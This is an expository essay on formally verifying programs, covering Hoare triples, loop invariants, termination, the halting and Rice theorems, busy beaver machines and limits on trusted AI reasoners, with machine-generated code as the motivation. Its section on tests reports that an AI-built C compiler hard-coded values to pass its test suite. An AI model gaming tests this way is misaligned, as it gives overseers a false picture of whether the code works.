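# Formal verification of program behaviour and its limits for machine-generated code

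## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification is the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The basic method dates from the mid-twentieth century. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among its large successes, but adds that industrial engineers seldom use it, even those who build medical devices and aircraft.

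Language models have given proofs of program correctness a new practical use. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical weights have been adjusted by training on a large amount of text. Given a piece of text, it computes which fragment is likely to come next. It writes code the same way it writes prose, adding one fragment at a time and recomputing from the longer text. This procedure does not guarantee that the finished program does what someone wanted, and such programs now commonly run without anyone reading them first, so some other method is needed to establish what they do.

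*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a change of the size now in question. Bun is a tool for running and bundling JavaScript programs, and its developers work at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner had many copies of Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, a change that added more than a million lines. Sumner justifies accepting the change by pointing to a test suite with a million individual checks and to further copies of Claude that looked for faults in every line. These reviewers caught real errors, including code that compiled cleanly but would have released the same block of memory twice. But we can't tell from the errors they caught how many they missed, and Sumner does not claim to have proved the new code correct.

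### Programs, behaviour and specifications

A program is a finite text in a programming language. Its behaviour is what happens when a machine runs that text: for each input, the succession of values that the variables take, and the result, if there is one. Dijkstra, in *On the reliability of programs*, located the programmer's difficulty in the gap between the two, since the text stands still while every claim about correctness concerns the computations that the text can set going. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, began from the position that the text is enough, and that pure deduction could in principle yield every consequence of running it. (The words "in principle" matter here, because no mechanical procedure can answer such questions for all programs.)

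A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do and under which conditions. For example, a specification for dividing whole numbers might require that, given x ≥ 0 and y > 0, the program return whole numbers q and r such that x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y. A program is correct only relative to a specification. A program for sorting names is neither correct nor incorrect until someone specifies the order, and every program satisfies a specification with no requirements. If a specification omits a requirement, a proof of correctness does not show that the program meets it.

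### Tests and proofs

A test checks a program's result on one chosen input, while a proof covers every input that satisfies the specification's conditions, including those nobody thought to try.

Dijkstra used the multiplication circuit of his university's computer to show how far testing falls short of proof. The machine multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, and at 2^14 multiplications per second it would have needed some 30,000 years to try all 2^54 pairs. At a billion multiplications per second the same test would take about seven months, but current processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying all 2^128 pairs at that speed would take on the order of 10^22 years. Dijkstra's often-quoted conclusion was that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that someone can try them all. For other programs, he proposed using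 the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box, so that a short argument can show why all the remaining cases must work too.

Passing tests is even weaker evidence of correctness for machine-generated code, because a model may see the tests while it writes. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that a 100,000-line C compiler, which Anthropic built with Claude, contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. De Moura created the proof assistant Lean and has a stake in the matter, and he grants that tests on randomly generated inputs would probably have caught this instance. Still, the general problem is easy to reproduce on a small scale. A "division program" that returns quotient 3 and remainder 2 when x is 17 and y is 5, and zeros otherwise, passes any test suite whose only entry is 17 divided by 5.

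Testing still has one advantage over proof, which is that it runs the real program on a real machine. As Hoare pointed out, a proof about the program text relies on the compiler and hardware treating that text as the proof assumes.

### The Hoare triple

Alan Turing described the core of the method on 24 June 1949 (Turing Archive, *AMT/B/8*), at a conference in Cambridge for the new EDSAC computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the talk. Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If the person who did the sum writes down only the final total, the checker must work through the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries, but if the column totals are there too, the checker can check each column separately. In the same way, a programmer should write down what is true at various points in the program, so that a checker can verify each step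 separately. Turing's example was a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition.

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, returned to the idea eighteen years later. He attached a logical statement to every arrow of a flowchart and worked out, for each kind of command, the condition under which the statement on the way in guarantees the statement on the way out. Hoare's paper of 1969 carried this over from flowcharts to program text, and its notation has lasted. In the modern form one writes

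{P} C {Q}

where C is a program or a part of one, P is the precondition (what must be true before C starts) and Q is the postcondition (what will be true when C has finished). For example, {x ≥ 1} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 2} is a true statement about a command that adds 1 to x. Hoare himself put the braces around the program. The present style, as Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic*, explain, lets the author of a proof insert further assertions between one command and the next.

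The triple has two readings. Partial correctness means that if P is true at the start and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. Total correctness means that if P is true at the start, then C finishes and Q is true at the end. A program that runs forever is partially correct for every postcondition, including 0 = 1, because it never reaches a final state in which the postcondition could be false.

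### A worked proof: division by repeated subtraction

Both Floyd and Hoare chose the same small program as an example. It divides x by y by taking y away from x as often as possible and counting the subtractions:

```
q := 0
r := x
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

For x = 17 and y = 5 the variables take these values:

| Moment | q | r | q·y + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 0 | 17 | 17 |
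| After pass 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| After pass 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| After pass 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

Now r is 2, which is less than 5, so the loop stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2, and the program passes this one test. A likely reason it should also succeed on other inputs is in the last column, where q·y + r stays the same on every pass even though q and r change.

The specification is the one above, with precondition x ≥ 0 and y > 0 and postcondition x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, where all variables are integers. Filliâtre uses the same specification in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*. Each part of the postcondition is needed. Without r < y, for example, a program could set q to 0 and r to x and stop. The full postcondition allows only one pair of values for q and r for given x and y, because two different remainders would have to differ by a nonzero multiple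 of y, and two numbers between 0 and y − 1 differ by less than y.

Loops are the hard part of such a proof because the number of passes often isn't known in advance. The proof handles this with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each pass. Hoare's rule for loops says that, for an invariant I, a loop condition B and a loop body S, if {I and B} S {I} holds, then so does {I} while B do S {I and not B}. In words, if one pass preserves I, then any number of passes preserves it, and B is false when the loop ends.

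For the division program the invariant is

x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0.

It is true at the start. After the first two commands, q is 0 and r is x, so the equation becomes x = 0·y + x, and r ≥ 0 follows from the precondition x ≥ 0.

Each pass of the loop preserves the invariant that x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. Suppose the invariant is true and the loop condition r ≥ y holds, so another pass begins. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1. The right-hand side of the equation becomes (q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + y + r − y = q·y + r, which still equals x. The new remainder r − y is at least 0 because r was at least y.

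The loop runs while r ≥ y, so it can end only when r < y. Together with the invariant, this implies the postcondition, x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y.

The argument never mentions 17 or 5, and it covers numbers of any size. It also reduces a question about a running program to three statements in which no program occurs:

1. If x ≥ 0 and y > 0, then x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0.
2. If x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ y, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0.
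3. If x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r < y, then x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y.

These are verification conditions, purely logical formulas whose truth implies that the program is correct (here, partially correct). A person or a tool derives the second one by working backwards through the loop body with Hoare's assignment rule. Under this rule, whatever must be true of a variable after an assignment must be true beforehand of the expression assigned to it. The invariant must be true after q := q + 1, so it must be true beforehand with q + 1 in place of q. Applying the rule to r := r − y then replaces r with r − y.

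Hoare wrote out his own version as a formal proof of twelve lines, using nine axioms about whole numbers such as x + y = y + x, and called it "excessively tedious". A machine can carry out the tedious steps, but the rules do not supply the invariant. A person or a program has to find a statement that is strong enough to imply the result and that every pass preserves. The statement r ≥ 0 is also an invariant of this loop, but it is useless by itself because it has no connection with x. Floyd had already seen that if a programmer tagged the entrances and one point in each innermost loop with statements, a program could fill in the remaining ones and then try to prove the conditions.

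### Termination, and division by zero

So far the proof shows only partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease for ever. Turing asked for such a quantity in 1949 and noted that it can also provide an upper bound on the running time. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (2025) gives the usual modern rule, in which each run of the loop body must preserve the invariant and decrease a measure t.

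In the division program, the measure is r. The program never changes y, so y remains a positive integer and is always at least 1. Each pass therefore lowers r by at least 1, and the invariant guarantees that r never falls below 0. Since r starts at x, the loop makes at most x passes. Floyd's proof used a pair of numbers that decreased at every command, but Filliâtre remarks that this is more than necessary, because r only has to fall once per pass.

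Without the condition y > 0, the program may never terminate. With x = 17 and y = 0, each pass subtracts 0 from 17 and adds 1 to q. The loop condition r ≥ 0 therefore stays true, and in ideal arithmetic q grows without end. The invariant still holds, since 17 = q·0 + 17 for every q, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem. The termination argument fails because it requires r − y < r, which becomes 17 < 17 when y = 0.

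Hoare's theorem about the program has no precondition, and it is true even when y = 0. Under the theorem, r is less than y whenever the program finishes. Hoare's variables range over the nonnegative integers, none of which is less than 0, so for y = 0 the theorem implies that the program never finishes. Hoare called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and stated that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* includes two versions written in the verification tool Why3. Hoare's is labelled "diverges", while the other requires a positive divisor and names r as the quantity that decreases.

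### Tools that do the checking

People prove large programs correct with the help of software rather than by hand. These tools fall into three broad families, which differ mainly in how much input they need from a person.

Model checkers explore the states a system can reach, usually in a simplified finite model or up to some bound, and look for one that violates the specification. If they find one, they return the sequence of steps that leads to it, which makes them very useful for explaining failures. With x and y between 0 and 255, the division program has only 65,536 starting points, and a model checker that looks for endless loops would soon find one at y = 0. Passing a check on that range would not show that the program works for larger numbers.

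Verifiers such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust, work much like the proof above. The programmer writes the code with its precondition, postcondition and loop invariants, and the tool derives the verification conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. Filliâtre's division program in Why3, a similar tool, needs just four annotations: the precondition, the postcondition, the invariant and the decreasing quantity. Dafny requires a termination proof by default, and according to Dafny's *Specifications*, a programmer who wants to skip it must mark the loop with "decreases *". However, a solver can fail on a true formula, and De Moura complains that it then gives little guidance, and that proofs that once worked may break when the solver changes.

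Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle take more effort to use but can prove more. A person or program writes the proof in a formal language, and automation fills in the routine steps. A small component called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. De Moura puts a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines of code, short enough for people to audit in full, though kernels have had errors too. The rest of the system can be unreliable, because the kernel should reject a faulty proof. Kleppmann would rather have a language model prove its code correct than have a person review it, because if the model makes up a false step, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

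## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

The proof of the division program needed a loop invariant, which someone had to find. Results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 imply that no tool can take any program and any specification and report, without help, whether the program is correct.

### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

The halting theorem concerns the simplest question about a program's behaviour, whether it ever stops. No single program can always finish and correctly answer, for every program M and input x, whether M halts on x.

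*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose someone has written H. They can then write another program, G, whose input y is the text of a program:

```
G(y):
    if H(y, y) answers "does not halt" then stop
    else loop forever
```

G can be run on its own text. If H outputs that G halts on this input, G loops forever. If H outputs that G does not halt, G halts at once. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

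Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of the functions that programs compute, meaning any property that some of these functions have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has such a property. The theorem applies only to behaviour, and some properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "while", are easy to decide.

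Correct division is a non-trivial property. Suppose a tool could decide, for every program, whether it divides correctly. To find out whether M halts on x, we could give the tool a program that runs M on x, discards the result and then runs a correct division program. This combined program divides correctly if M halts on x and otherwise never returns anything, so the tool would decide the halting problem. Partial correctness is also undecidable, because a program that runs M on x and then returns a wrong quotient is partially correct exactly when M never halts on x.

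Both theorems show that no single algorithm can be right about all programs. A given program can still have a proof, as the division program does. The theorems also allow a tool that sometimes returns "don't know", as verifiers in effect do when they stop without a result.

Research on the "busy beaver" problem shows how far case-by-case work can go. The problem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. A machine's size is its number of states, roughly the rows of that table. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that Tibor Radó proposed in 1962 to look for the machine of a given size that runs longest before halting. No algorithm can find this longest running time for every size, because anyone who knew it could tell whether a machine of that size halts by running it for that many steps. Researchers have nevertheless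 settled whether each of the about 17 trillion machines with five states and two symbols halts, and checked the proof in Rocq. The longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Work on six states continues, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reports that more of these machines were settled in September 2026, largely because of AI solvers.

### A program that searches for a contradiction

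The halting theorem also limits what any one theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, can prove about programs. Suppose a theory's theorems are all true and a program can list its axioms. If the theory settled whether every program halts, a tool could decide the halting problem by searching the theorems one by one for the answer. No tool can decide the halting problem, so the theory must leave some program unsettled. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem helps to identify one. A theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list.

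Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, turn this into a statement about a program, which they call Z:

1. Z applies the rules of T to its axioms in every possible way, so that it eventually reaches every theorem of T. It halts if it reaches 0 = 1, and only then.
2. If T is consistent, 0 = 1 is not a theorem, so Z runs forever.
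3. The link between Z and consistency is elementary enough to prove within T. If T proved that Z runs forever, it would therefore also prove that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T cannot do that. So Z runs forever, and T cannot prove it.

Z is not hard to understand, and anyone who believes that T is consistent should expect Z to run forever. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (2016) makes the point more generally, with programs that are easily seen to be correct but that a given powerful and true theory cannot prove correct. A stronger theory can supply the missing proof. For example, T together with the axiom "T is consistent" proves that Z runs forever. But there is another program that runs forever without the stronger theory being able to prove it.

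Yedidia and Aaronson built such a machine, with 7,910 states, for ZFC, the set theory on which most of modern mathematics rests. To keep it small, they had it search for a counterexample to a statement about graphs rather than list the theorems of ZFC. The statement is due to Harvey Friedman and, if true, implies that ZFC is consistent. Their result assumes that a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent, and according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* it also relies on a result for which Friedman has published no proof.

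Later machines are much smaller. Stefan O'Rear reached 1,919 states within the same month, which *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* compares to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. The record was 432 states in August 2025, and it fell from 335 to 215 in ten days of October 2026. People working with ChatGPT produced two of the machines in between, and Vladimir Reshetnikov used Claude to formalise the current 215-state machine in Rocq. The smallest size at which this set theory fails to settle the busy beaver question is therefore between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

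Even a short program can behave in ways that ordinary mathematics cannot settle, but every machine in this contest was designed to search for a contradiction or something equivalent. The contest gives no reason to think that a payroll system or a file server has the same problem.

### Unprovable, unproved, and too long to prove

A program may lack a termination proof for quite different reasons, and only some of them have to do with Gödel.

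Goodstein sequences show how a theory can be too weak to prove that a program terminates. Each sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2, and so on. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, and replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it. The base goes up by 1 at each step. From 3 the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and reaches 0 only after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, so a program that computes the sequence until it reaches 0 terminates on every input. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, cannot prove that every sequence reaches 0, although it can prove this for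 each starting number.

Like the termination proof for the division program, Goodstein's proof uses a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. His quantity is an infinite ordinal, obtained by replacing the base with an infinite number. ZFC includes a theory of such ordinals, and Lean and Rocq can handle them too, so a person who is stuck in Peano arithmetic can move to a stronger system.

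With the Collatz loop, nobody knows whether a proof exists:

```
while n ≠ 1 do
    if n is even then n := n / 2
    else n := 3·n + 1
```

From 5, n takes the values 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop ends for every positive n. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*, considers a proof out of reach of current techniques. *Weakly and Strongly Admissible Triplets for a Collatz-Type Map* (2026) cites a claim that a computer search in 2025 confirmed the conjecture up to 2^71, but such a search cannot prove it for every n. ProofAtlas, a site for mathematics done with AI agents, lists a September 2026 manuscript with a Lean-checked proof that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. It adds that the full conjecture remains open, and Evans (2026), in the newspaper column *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*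 of 26 November, still describes it as easy to state and hard to prove. No one has shown that ZFC cannot settle the conjecture.

An unproved statement can become a theorem, as may have just happened to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a machine with 5,372 states that halts only if the hypothesis is false. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof takes up roughly 17 million lines of code, and that two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, the Clay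 Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, is waiting for formal verification to finish. If the proof stands, it also proves that the 5,372-state machine never halts.

A proof may also exist but be far too long. Every program that halts has at least one proof that it does, the complete record of its run. One six-state Turing machine halts only after more than 7.4 × 10^36,534 steps, so nobody could write that record down. People found a shorter proof for this machine, but there is no guarantee of one in general. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* takes the shortest termination proof of each halting program of size n and defines g(n) as the length of the longest of these. No computable function is an upper bound on g. If one were, a tool could try every proof up to that length and, on finding none, conclude that the program never halts, which would contradict the halting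 theorem. So even if we allowed 2^(2^n) pages for a program of size n, some halting program would have no termination proof that fits.

### Cook and Clarke on the limits of Hoare logic

Hoare's rules cannot prove every true triple. If a program C begins by setting all its variables, the triple {true} C {false} is true exactly when C never halts, because no final state satisfies "false". If a mechanical proof system could prove every true triple of this form, a tool could run C while searching for a proof of its triple. Eventually either C would halt or the search would find a proof, so the tool would decide the halting problem.

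Stephen Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, identified where the gap lies. A proof in Hoare's style combines rules about commands with statements about data, such as the three verification conditions of the division program. Cook assumed that a prover may use every true statement about the data without proving it, and that the language of assertions can express the conditions that arise in the proof. Under these assumptions, Hoare's rules are enough to prove every true partial-correctness triple for a simple language with assignments, conditionals and while loops, a property logicians call relative completeness.

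The difficult part is to show that every loop has a suitable invariant. One that always works is "if the loop continues from the current values and stops, the postcondition Q will be true". This statement is true before the first pass if the triple is true, each pass preserves it, and it implies Q once the loop condition is false. Arithmetic can express it because a single number can encode a whole finite run of a program, using a technique Gödel invented.

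For these simple programs, the incompleteness comes entirely from arithmetic, where no program can generate a list of true axioms that proves every truth. Verification still isn't automatic, because Cook's invariant nearly restates what the prover wants to show, and no computer could supply all the true arithmetic statements he assumes. But if someone fails to verify a correct loop, the cause is a poor choice of invariant or a true formula they could not prove, not a missing rule about loops.

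Edmund Clarke's *Programming Language Constructs for Which It Is Impossible to Obtain Good Hoare Axiom Systems* (1979) showed that Cook's result does not extend to every programming language. One example is a language with nested recursive procedures that can take other procedures as parameters, under the usual scope rules for variable names. If its variables can hold only "true" and "false", every statement about the data is easy to decide, so being given the true statements, as in Cook's result, adds nothing. The halting problem for this language is still undecidable, because the chain of unfinished procedure calls can serve as unlimited memory. A relatively complete set of Hoare rules would decide it, by the same parallel search as before, so no such set exists. Here the obstacle is in the language, and Clarke also discussed restrictions that remove it. Even without those restrictions,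 a particular program that uses these features may have a proof.

### Finite memory

Real computers have finite memory, unlike a Turing machine with its endless tape, so the halting question is decidable for them in principle. A program's state is the content of all its memory, including its place in the program text. If a program that runs without outside input reaches the same state twice, it will repeat the steps in between forever. If such a program has S possible states and has not halted after S steps, it never will, so a tool could determine whether it halts by running it for S steps.

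The trouble is the size of S. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible contents:

| Memory | Bits | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| The division program's x, y, q and r, at 64 bits each | 256 | about 10^77 |
| One kilobyte | 8,192 | about 10^2,466 |
| 16 gigabytes | about 137 billion | a number with some 41 billion digits |

Every additional bit doubles the number of possible states. Researchers in model checking call this state explosion, and much of their work is finding ways to avoid listing the states one by one.

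*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* adapts the proof of the halting theorem to show that, in the worst case, predicting what a program will do takes about as long as running it. Suppose a tool could always determine, within n − 2 steps, whether a program halts within n steps. Someone could then write a program that runs the tool on itself and does the opposite of what the tool predicts, with one step left over. The prediction would be wrong, so no such tool can exist.

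But the worst case again concerns all programs together, and a fault in a particular program can be much easier to find. With 64-bit variables, x = 17 and y = 0, the division program keeps r at 17 while q counts up to its largest value and returns to 0. No state repeats until then, which takes about 585 years at a billion passes per second. Trying to prove termination reveals the same fault immediately, because r never decreases.

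### Programs written to be provable

Many advocates of formal verification, among them the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, reply to the undecidability results that engineers do not have to deal with arbitrary programs. They can write programs so that a proof exists, and refuse to run any program that comes without one. If a program's termination depended on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a reviewer ought to reject it whether or not the conjecture is true. (It is still open. In September 2026 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported a proof, obtained with an OpenAI model, of a weaker version in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors.)

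The halting theorem does not prevent a tool from accepting only programs with proofs, provided that it may also reject correct programs. Some languages go further and accept only programs that terminate. Suppose a program can list all the accepted programs p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, each of which takes a number and always returns one. Then the function that maps n to pₙ(n) + 1 is computable and always has a value, but no program on the list computes it. Any such language therefore leaves out some computable functions, although engineers may never need them.

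Useful programs sometimes depend on open conjectures. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness relied on a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rabin's later randomised version avoids that assumption but has a small, known chance of error. A slower test from 2002 also needs no conjecture. The example supports the reply, since designers found ways around the conjecture, although the 2002 test came a quarter of a century after Miller's.

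A program that runs other people's programs can usually be verified. An interpreter is correct if it carries out each instruction as the language defines it, so verifying it does not require knowing whether the interpreted program will halt.

The reply is weakest for code that already exists. The verified compilers and kernels show that people can prove large programs correct, but their builders designed them with a proof in mind. The million lines that Claude added to Bun were not written that way. Undecidability does not rule out a proof that they are correct, but nothing about their origin makes it likely that such a proof would be short.

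### An accurate and trusted system

The reply from design is not available to a tool that must judge whatever programs people submit. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, written for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, derive a striking conclusion about such tools. No AI system, they claim, can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Their definitions are strict:

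- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs terminate on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, Gödel_program, which takes a program P and a record T as input. It checks whether T is a genuine step-by-step record of A examining P and concluding that P always terminates. If it is, and if P accepts a program and a record as input, Gödel_program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it stops.

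If A is accurate, Gödel_program always terminates, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P terminates. But an accurate A can never conclude that Gödel_program terminates. If it did, Gödel_program, given its own text and a record T of A reaching that conclusion, would call itself on the same input without end, and A's answer would be false. (Panigrahy and Sharan instead derive a contradiction from a program with two outputs for one input, but the endless run is enough.) People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can conclude that Gödel_program terminates, which A cannot do.

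The person has proved only that if A is accurate, then Gödel_program terminates. To conclude that it does terminate, the person relies on trust in A, which Panigrahy and Sharan say may rest on incomplete tests or a mistaken theory. Nothing prevents A from proving the same conditional statement. But Gödel_program's behaviour depends on A's answer and not on the person's, so A would make the unconditional conclusion false by stating it, while the person would not.

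A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could therefore answer just as the person does. And if the person's reasoning could be written as a program, the same construction would produce a question that the person could not answer accurately. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a reasoner and anyone, human or machine, who assumes it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan distance their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem places human minds above machines, and they mention the main objection to that argument, that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. But their definition of human-level reasoning makes the result sound broader than it is, since a system that had solved every other problem in mathematics would still not meet the definition because of Gödel_program.

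Panigrahy and Sharan concede that their examples are worst cases and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also argue that neither retraining A nor limiting the running time removes the limitation. A new version of A trained to recognise Gödel_program has a Gödel_program of its own. For any limit of T steps, there is a program with a short proof, assuming A is accurate, that it does not halt within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

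The important feature of these examples for verifying ordinary code is that each program refers to the system that judges it, which the division program does not do. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such calls may not be implausible once AI systems are general-purpose, and an agent whose code calls a model to approve that same code would be a similar case. Requiring A to submit its proofs to a kernel would change what people have to trust, since A's mistakes would then do no harm. The limit would remain, because the kernel's logic cannot prove its own consistency, and anyone who accepts a proof from it is already assuming more than it can prove.

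## Whether understanding a program amounts to having a proof of it

Undecidability concerns all programs at once, whereas engineers mostly care about programs that somebody wrote for a purpose and more or less understands. If a programmer knows why a program works, it is natural to think that a proof already exists in outline and that someone only has to write it out. The argument behind this thought has three premises:

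1. Whoever understands a program has a reason to believe that it behaves in a certain way on all inputs.
2. That person can state the reason as an informal argument.
3. Someone can turn any sound informal argument into a formal proof.

*People Don't Write Programs* disputes the argument that every program people understand has a proof. It retells the argument as a story in which a programmer has a mental model of why the program should work, and the model must be simple enough to fit in a human mind. If the model is right, translating it into a proof should not be too hard. If it is wrong, a model checker will find a counterexample, or the programmer will get stuck in the proof.

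"Has a proof" can mean that a proof exists or, more strongly, that someone could produce one with reasonable effort. Even the weaker claim requires a strong enough theory, because people understand some programs whose behaviour a given set of axioms cannot settle, such as a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory.

### Understanding the division program

Suppose two people both claim to know the division program. Ann has run it on a dozen pairs of numbers and seen the right answer each time. Ben explains that each pass takes one y out of the remainder and adds one to the count, so that the count and the remainder together always make up the whole of x. When less than one y is left, the count is the quotient. Ben uses no symbols, but each part of his explanation has a counterpart in the formal proof:

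| Ben's explanation | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|
| At the start, all of x is in the remainder | x = 0·y + x |
| Each pass moves one y from the remainder to the count | If x = q·y + r, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) |
| A pass never takes away more than is there | If r ≥ y, then r − y ≥ 0 |
| The loop stops when less than one y is left | When r ≥ y is false, r < y |
| The remainder keeps shrinking, so the loop must stop | r falls by at least 1 on each pass and never goes below 0 |

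The statement that count and remainder always make up the whole of x is the loop invariant in ordinary words. Someone who understands it can also predict what a change to the program will do. Suppose a colleague replaces the loop condition r ≥ y with r > y. Dividing 17 by 5 still gives quotient 3 and remainder 2, so Ann might notice nothing. Ben can see that the invariant still holds but that the loop may now stop with a remainder equal to y. For example, dividing 10 by 5 now gives quotient 1 and remainder 5.

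Ben's explanation leaves out the condition y > 0, which he would notice when the termination proof failed. Formalising an explanation can therefore show that it was incomplete.

Someone else may understand the same program differently. Dividing 17 by 5 gives one more than dividing 12 by 5, with the same remainder, so each pass replaces the problem with a smaller one. This leads to another invariant: the quotient of x by y equals q plus the quotient of r by y, and x and r leave the same remainder when divided by y. Each pass preserves this too, and once r is less than y it implies the postcondition, so this way of understanding the program also leads to a proof.

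### Knowing a large program by experience

Few people know a large program the way Ben knows this one. *People Don't Write Programs* estimates that the average business system has about five million lines, with scores or hundreds of programmers working on it at once. It also estimates that in a good team, many of them vaguely understand 30 to 80 per cent of the system and thoroughly understand 5 to 10 per cent. The essay gives no source for these figures, but the general picture is plausible. Each member of such a team wrote only some of the program's features, which interact with thousands of others.

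The essay reconstructs the reasoning by which a programmer can still add a feature with some confidence. A large system must tolerate changes to have survived for years, so the effects of this change will probably be local. If they aren't local, they will probably be minor, and if they aren't minor, tests will soon reveal them. The essay compares this to a car buyer's confidence that the purchase won't topple the Swedish economy. The argument is reasonable and explains a good deal of programmers' success, but it relies on past experience and not on what the code does, so formalising it would not produce a proof about the program.

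An advocate of verification can reply that nobody has to understand the whole. If each component has a specification, and the specifications together imply what the system should do, different people can prove different parts correct. Hoare's rules already work like this, since the rule for loops uses a statement about the loop body and doesn't depend on how the body is written.

*People Don't Write Programs* raises two difficulties for this reply. One is that features people care about often span several components. Suppose a slideshow program should warn the user before saving over an existing file. Adding the warning means changing the save operation's specification. If autosave uses the same operation, its behaviour changes too, and the program may meet its new specification while doing something nobody wanted.

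The other difficulty is theoretical, because full knowledge of two parts does not guarantee that anyone can work out what they do together. A pushdown automaton is a simple machine whose only unlimited memory is a stack, and it can access only the top item. An algorithm can quickly decide whether one deterministic pushdown automaton halts, but no algorithm can decide this for every pair of them that exchange messages, because two stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape. Like the halting theorem, this result is about the worst case, and most software components are designed to interact in much more limited ways.

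Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, gave historical evidence that software can be good without anyone having an argument that it works for every input. Hardly any of the software he discussed had a formal proof. Twenty years earlier, he recalled, people had reasonably expected unreliability to limit the size of programs. Professionally written code reached customers with between one and ten correctable errors per thousand lines. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines that received thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited an analysis by Mackenzie of several thousand deaths attributable to dependence on computers, in which software errors explained only ten or so.

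Hoare attributed software's reliability to ordinary engineering methods, including design reviews, severe tests, the removal of errors from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Some of these bring no insight into the particular program. In his view, a test mainly checks the people and methods that produced the code. Debugging works surprisingly well, and he suggested that this may be because some bugs cause failures quickly, so programmers find and fix them, while a larger number rarely cause failures and stay in the program. A program that is reliable for this reason can't be proved fully correct, because it still contains bugs.

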